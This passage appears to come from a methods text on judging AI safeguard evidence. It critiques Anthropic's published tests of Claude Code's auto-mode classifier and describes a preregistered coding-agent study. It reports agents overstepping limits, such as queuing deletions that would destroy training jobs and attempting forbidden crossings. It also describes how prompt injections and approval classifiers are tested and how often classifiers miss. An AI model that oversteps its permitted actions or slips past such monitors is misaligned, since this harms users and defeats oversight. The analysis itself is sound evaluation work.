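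Only the Canadian advice would allow a report of cost alone, because it lets evaluators choose their question as long as they state it clearly. A report titled "Token cost of a deletion check", with its method, interval and limits, would meet its requirements. The same report would be incomplete under the guidance that calls for evidence of benefit. The invented team's nine-part report does better because it publishes both arms and gives readers a way to judge the evidence. It still wouldn't and shouldn't satisfy a regulator who wanted proof that the risk is acceptable, because the team has no such proof.

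### Deciding in advance what counts as no verdict

A team that decides what its results mean only after seeing them will often find a reading that favours its safeguard. The team can avoid this by writing down before the test which results will count as evidence of a benefit, which will count as evidence against one, and which will be inconclusive. Dhuri's study shows how this works in practice.

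Dhuri gave four coding agents small programming projects under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word file of rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length. The hypotheses, the analysis code and the rules for reaching a verdict went into a public archive before the run. For each hypothesis, the rules allowed three verdicts based on the 95% interval:

- Supported, if the interval excluded zero effect in the predicted direction.
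- Refuted, if the whole interval lay within a band of effects too small to matter. For most rates, the band was ten percentage points.
- Inconclusive, if neither applied.

With fewer than 20 observations, there would be no verdict at all.

The main hypothesis was that agents would write fewer bugs with the rules file. Automatic checkers flagged 31 suspicious pieces of code. Dhuri read them all without knowing which condition they came from, and all 31 were false alarms. All 56 pairs of runs were therefore tied at zero bugs, and the usual calculation gives a difference of zero with an interval from zero to zero. The study's rules for interpreting results had classed such an interval as inconclusive, even though it looks like perfect proof that the file makes no difference. They also allowed "refuted" only if agents wrote at least half a bug per project without the file. Dhuri concluded that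 "this test could not tell".

Another hypothesis was that agents would follow the rules less closely as a task went on. New flags per 100 lines of code rose by 2.18 between the first step and the third. The interval was −0.08 to 4.96 by one method and 0.11 to 4.93 by another, and only the first includes zero. Dhuri had named the first method in advance, so the result was inconclusive. A researcher who chose after seeing both intervals could have used the second method and reported that agents forget their instructions, and the choice would have looked like a technical detail.

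The limit of 20 observations mattered at the forbidden boundaries. Dhuri's prepaid credit for one of the agents ran out, leaving 15 runs per condition at each boundary instead of 20. Agents tried to cross in three runs without the file and two with it. Dhuri reported these counts without giving a verdict.

In the same study, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the rules file, because Codex applied one of the rules to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The average loss across all four agents was 7.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 13.4. Dhuri had asked in advance whether the loss would stay under five points, and the verdict was inconclusive because the interval included five. A reader who saw only "inconclusive" would miss that the file almost certainly did some damage on these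 tasks, so a verdict should always appear next to its interval.

Dhuri worked alone, wrote both the rules file and the hidden tests, and had nobody to double-check the readings. Publishing the plan let readers compare what Dhuri planned with what ran, but it didn't prevent the mistake in the script.

The invented team could adopt similar rules for its next test, based on the failure rate with the check divided by the failure rate without it.

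| Result | What the team will write |
|---|---|
| Fewer than six failures in both arms together | No verdict |
| 95% interval for the ratio entirely below 1 | The check reduces stray deletions on these tasks |
| Interval entirely above 1 | The check increases them |
| Interval entirely above 0.75 | The check prevents less than a quarter of them |
| Anything else | No verdict |

The minimum is six failures because no split of five or fewer can reach a p-value below 0.05. A stricter team could follow *Principles and Guidelines*, which sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005. The team would then need at least nine failures without the check and none with it. Two of the verdicts can apply at once. For example, an interval from 0.80 to 0.95 would mean the check works but prevents less than a quarter of deletions.

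In the plan, the team also has to define a failure, state how it will handle runs that crash, and fix the number of tasks. If the team looked at the results after every thousand tasks and stopped as soon as they were significant, it would find a false benefit more often than the 5% threshold suggests. The team can look early only if it has chosen a method that allows for repeated looks.

Writing the rules first also helps a team see whether a test is worth running. With 1,000 tasks per arm and a failure rate of 0.2%, the team would have reached no verdict under these rules about 98% of the time, even if the check were perfect. It could have expected its $824 of runs to measure little besides the check's cost.

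## Judging a published report: Claude Code's auto mode

The methods the invented team used on its own check also work on released safeguards. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, but the classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

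Anthropic published test results in March 2026, when auto mode was opt-in, and again in August, when it announced that the mode would become the default on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Many people therefore rely on the classifier without having chosen it, so it matters whether the published figures support Anthropic's claims.

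### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Error | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in staff sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Real cases in which the agent overstepped | 52 | Misses | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

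Anthropic gave the rates and sample sizes but no confidence intervals. The intervals here are Wilson intervals, calculated by assuming that 0.4% means 40 false blocks and 17% means 9 misses. They are probably too narrow because they treat the actions as independent, and many of the 10,000 actions must have come from the same sessions.

The drawback is again much better known than the benefit. The false-block rate is unlikely to be off by more than about a third, but the classifier might miss anywhere from one in eleven real cases to nearly one in three. Anthropic handled this fairly well. It printed the sample size above the rate and explained why the sample was so small. It called the 17% miss rate "the honest number", although the synthetic tests would have given a more flattering one. It also warned readers not to replace careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

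One figure in the same table doesn't fit its sample size. The classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the filter alone misses 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Dropping a few cases doesn't explain the figure either, because no number of misses out of 52 or fewer cases rounds to 6.6%. An average over repeated runs could explain it (24 misses across seven runs of the 52 cases, for example), but Anthropic doesn't say how it got the figure. If it is an average, the 17% may be one too, and 9 of 52 is only a guess. The discrepancy probably has a harmless explanation, but it concerns the smallest and most important of the three samples, and publishing the counts would have prevented it.

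A more serious problem is that Anthropic used the real cases while designing the classifier. It adjusted the first stage to miss fewer of these cases and used them to compare versions of the classifier. It doesn't mention reserving any for a final test. The miss rate on new cases could therefore be higher than 17%, just as a safeguard built to stop past accidents may work less well on new ones. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

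The benefit also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, and Anthropic didn't say how many sessions it took to find the 52 cases. It called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval, but said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the August evidence concerns a third group, people who approve requests without paying much attention.

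### Costs without figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier's token use as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call", but gives no figure. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a command. Anthropic stopped charging for these tokens on four plans. Customers who reached Claude Code through other routes still had to pay for them for at least another month, and would have needed the figure to budget.

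Neither post gives a figure for delay. The August post gives no false-block rate, even though Anthropic had by then changed the classifier to catch more attacks, and such changes often block more legitimate work. The only published rate comes from Anthropic's own staff and is five months older than the decision to make auto mode the default. It isn't clear whether the 10,000 actions include file reads and edits, which never reach the classifier. If half of them were reads and edits, the false-block rate among the actions the classifier checked would double to 0.8%.

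Anthropic also reports that, on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes sent for review). If auto mode caused this increase, the time it saves users could easily outweigh every drawback above. But the people who adopted it may already have been heavier users, and the post doesn't compare the same people before and after they switched.

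One customer, Gusto, supplied a count of blocks. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one, which Anthropic presents as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Suppose that every block was a mistake and that the false-block rate was the 0.4% measured in March. The share of sessions with at least one block would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)^n

where n is the number of checked actions in a session. This reaches 10% at about 26 actions, if the errors are independent. A long coding session could easily contain that many. Gusto could therefore have seen the same 10% if the classifier had never blocked anything dangerous.

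The second half of the claim has better support. If 10% of sessions included a block of any kind, at most 10% included a false one, and 90% ran without interruption. So the figure is some evidence of how much auto mode disrupts users but almost no evidence of its benefit, although Anthropic introduces it the other way around.

The post's three examples from inside Anthropic are more convincing, because readers can see what the agent was about to do in each case. In one, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The examples show that the classifier sometimes stops serious accidents that nobody staged, but readers can't tell how often, because Anthropic chose the examples and gave no total.

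### Planted commands and paid testers

For its largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Each worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The researchers replaced the text of one approval request per tester with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the full table.

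| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

This is the strongest evidence in either post. Planting the commands solved the shortage that had limited the March test to 52 cases, and giving the classifier the same commands as the testers made the comparison fair. The classifier did better on 800 of the 806 commands where their results differed. Luck can't explain that difference, so the classifier clearly does better than similar testers on commands of this kind.

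It is less certain that auto mode would beat ordinary users by as much as it beat the testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and that may have made them careless. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic found that real users approve 97% of requests, which is some evidence that they are inattentive too, but nearly all of those requests are presumably harmless, and a careful reader would approve them as well. The study did not compare auto mode with a user who reads each command closely. Anthropic had said in March that such a user might be better off without auto mode.

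The 89% also depends on which commands the researchers planted, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones there were. If the classifier's verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 87% to 91%. But if there were only ten commands, used equally often, and the classifier always treated each one the same way, catching nine of the ten would give a rate close to the published one, with an interval of about 60% to 98%. The verdicts on each command probably vary, because the classifier also receives the user's earlier messages, but readers can't tell how much. Publishing the list of commands and the result for each would show them.

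A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so a catch rate needs a false-block rate from the same sessions, which the study doesn't report. The March figure of 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked partly fills this gap, but the August test used a later version of the classifier.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. He points out that the remaining 11% of the planted commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

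Because the commands were staged, the experiment also doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevents in real use. If the agent attempted one such command in every 10,000 requests, the classifier would stop about 89% of them and people like the testers about 14%. Auto mode would then stop about three more dangerous commands per 40,000 requests. If the agent attempted one in every million requests, the gain would be a hundredth of that. The experiment gives a very good measure of the share caught, but how often the agent attempts such commands is still unknown, as it was in March.

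### Sessions that people sorted themselves into

Anthropic also looked at real harm. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model assessed how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

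Nobody assigned these people to a mode, so the gap doesn't establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious accidents, though it may. In March, Anthropic had advised users to keep reviewing actions by hand on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval, and an agent is more likely to damage a live database when it's working on one. This difference in work could produce the whole gap, even if the classifier did nothing. The bias could also run the other way, because people leave auto mode running for longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage.

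A second problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. Here is an invented case in which the modes are equally dangerous.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

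Auto mode will look safer than it is if the system flags more harmless sessions in that mode, perhaps because they are longer, and less safe than it is if the system flags fewer. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode. Those numbers would also show how uncertain the comparison is. With about 100 flagged sessions per mode, the percentages would mean roughly six harmful sessions against two, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 per mode, they would mean 63 against 24, a difference almost certainly too large to be luck.

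Anthropic has so many users that it could run a proper trial much more easily than the invented team. When it made auto mode the default, it could have given the new setting to a random half of new users a few weeks before the rest. Both groups would have had a form of approval that Anthropic already offered, and anyone could have switched. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic would count harm by the mode each person was given, even if they later changed it. If serious unintended harm occurs in one session in 10,000 with manual approval and auto mode halves that rate, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have 80% power. Most teams couldn't run a trial that large, but Anthropic perhaps could because its coding agent is popular.

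### The 720 failed attacks

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models against 72 such attacks, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Anthropic had not seen the attacks beforehand, which makes the test more convincing.

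The report of zero successes in 720 attempts still needs an upper bound on the success rate. If all the attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.4%. But each of the 72 attacks was tried ten times, and attempts at the same attack are very similar. If they always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the bound would be 4.1%. The right value is between the two and depends on how correlated those attempts are. The same test produced successful attacks on an OpenAI model, and reporting how many of the 72 attacks succeeded at least once there would help readers estimate the correlation.

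Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts, because the attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used unchanged against the newer ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

These limits matter less than the result without the safeguard. With auto mode's protections switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The post doesn't give the counts behind this average, but the two published rates for OpenAI's model, 5.83% and 19.03%, match 42 and 137 successes out of 720. Each model therefore probably faced 720 attempts in each setting. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it covers 2,160 attempts and matches two successes (0.093%).

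If that inference is right, the test found two successful attacks without the safeguard and none with it, the same inconclusive result as the invented team's. In the heading above the result, Anthropic says that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but the test mainly shows that the models resisted these attacks on their own. Anthropic nearly admits this when it describes the results as "a measurement of the underlying model", because the test used an outside browser connection and left out some of the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. With only 0.09% of attacks succeeding without the safeguard, the testers would have needed about 8,600 independent attempts in each setting to have a good chance of detecting the effect of even a perfect safeguard.

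Only OpenAI's safeguard shows a clear effect in this test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when a reviewing model checked its actions, a fall of about 69%. The Claude models did far better in both settings, so this fall doesn't make OpenAI's product the safer one. But it shows that an attack test can measure a safeguard's effect if enough attacks succeed without it. Trajectory Labs could have learned more about auto mode by using attacks optimised against the newer Claude models, if some of those attacks worked.

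The Decoder also reports a browser test from the Opus 5 documentation, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios as long as auto mode was on. This is more promising than a zero that would be almost as likely without the safeguard, but how promising depends on how many attacks succeeded with auto mode off. One success would add very little, while ten would be strong evidence that auto mode works.

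Anthropic got better evidence about the classifier from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic reported the new misses as well as the gains, though few people would have noticed if it had left the misses out.

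The summary figure is weaker. The miss rate "fell from 12% to 7%", but this combines the reserved attacks with the ones that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the old version missed 12% of the reserved set too, the new one would miss

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

That is only slightly worse, so pooling probably didn't make the result look much better. But the report should have given the result for the reserved set separately, with counts. The pilot compares two versions of the classifier, so it shows that the newer one catches more of these attacks, but not how much auto mode helps compared with having no classifier. Anthropic warned against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

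### An outside test that found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in April and reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that it let through 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81.0%. The 95% interval is 73.8% to 87.4%, allowing for several actions coming from one task. Someone who remembers only that Anthropic reported 17% might conclude that one of the two figures is badly wrong.

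Both rates can be right because they describe different actions. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of chore, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computing cluster. Many were deliberately vague, for example a remark that a stale job "could use attention". The agent could also reach very similar items that belonged to other people or that the user hadn't mentioned, and a fixed rule determined which items it was allowed to touch. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where there are rarely so many similar items to confuse. The researchers themselves say the two rates aren't comparable.

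They also counted differently. Their 81% covers every harmful action the agent attempted, including 51 edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Of the 91 harmful actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64, or 70.3%. The paper gives both rates. The first is relevant to a user who wants to know what auto mode stops, and the second to an engineer who wants to improve the classifier.

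The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of chores the testers chose, as with the invented team's staged deletions. One of the four chores, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 37 out of 58, or 64%.

| Harmful actions | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the classifier was strengthened | Not given | 7% |
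| Clearly dangerous planted commands (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of overstepping (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous chores (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, which may explain some of the spread, but most of it probably comes from differences in how hard the cases were. Which row to use as auto mode's miss rate depends on the actions a reader expects their own agent to attempt.

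False blocks varied just as much. In the same study, auto mode stopped 22 of 111 safe actions, or 19.8%, about fifty times the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's staff sessions. The rate was higher partly because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command, and each retry counted separately. A user whose daily work resembles these chores should expect many more interruptions than Anthropic's staff had.

Ji and colleagues make some reporting mistakes of their own. Within weeks of its publication, they cited Anthropic's 17% as a rate "on production traffic", leaving out its most important qualification, that it comes from 52 hand-picked cases. They also claim a "modest net benefit" from auto mode without giving an interval. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks harmlessly with auto mode and 29.7% without it, which fits 42 and 38 of the 128 tasks. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated gives a range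 from about 8 percentage points worse with auto mode to 14 points better. A paired analysis might narrow that range, but a difference of four tasks out of 128, with one run each, isn't enough to claim a benefit, even in a paper that is mostly critical of auto mode.

Another language model judged whether each action was harmful. A person checked 50 of its judgements and disagreed with six. The researchers found that reversing those six labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. But if people disagreed equally often with the rest, about 30 of the study's 253 actions would have disputed labels, so the 1.5-point figure understates the uncertainty. Still, far more labels than that would have to change to bring 81% close to 17%.

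More studies like this would help, but outsiders can't test the classifier separately because Anthropic hasn't released it. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, had to measure auto mode inside Claude Code. It could score auto mode only on actions the agent attempted, so the results for auto mode cover fewer cases than those for the other defences.

### Two claims rewritten

The August post opens with a sweeping claim about manual review and later makes a narrower one about attacks. Anthropic's own figures are enough to rewrite the first claim, and rewriting the second also requires the inferred number of attempts.

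| Published claim | Claim that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review." | "Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, and paid testers refused 143. In flagged sessions, serious unintended harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but users chose their own mode. Our attack tests did not include manual review." |
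| "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk" | "With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three models. With it off, only 0.09% succeeded, so this test could not show how much auto mode adds." |

The original version of the first claim covers five measures: internal attacks by Anthropic's staff, the work with Apollo, the injection test, the paid testers and the real sessions. The post gives results for manual approval in only the last two. It gives no figures for the internal attacks. The injection test compared auto mode with no approval, and the work with Apollo compared auto mode with an older version of itself. A reader who takes "every measure" literally will believe that manual approval did worse than auto mode on all five, when the post shows this for only two, and one of those two comparisons wasn't fair.

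The rewritten claims are longer and less appealing as marketing, but the first still contains Anthropic's best result, and 937 against 143 is strong enough without the word "every". Much of the rewriting was needed because the post's first paragraphs were less careful than its end, where Anthropic wrote that it believes auto mode reduces risk for most users, that the mode does not eliminate risk, and that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
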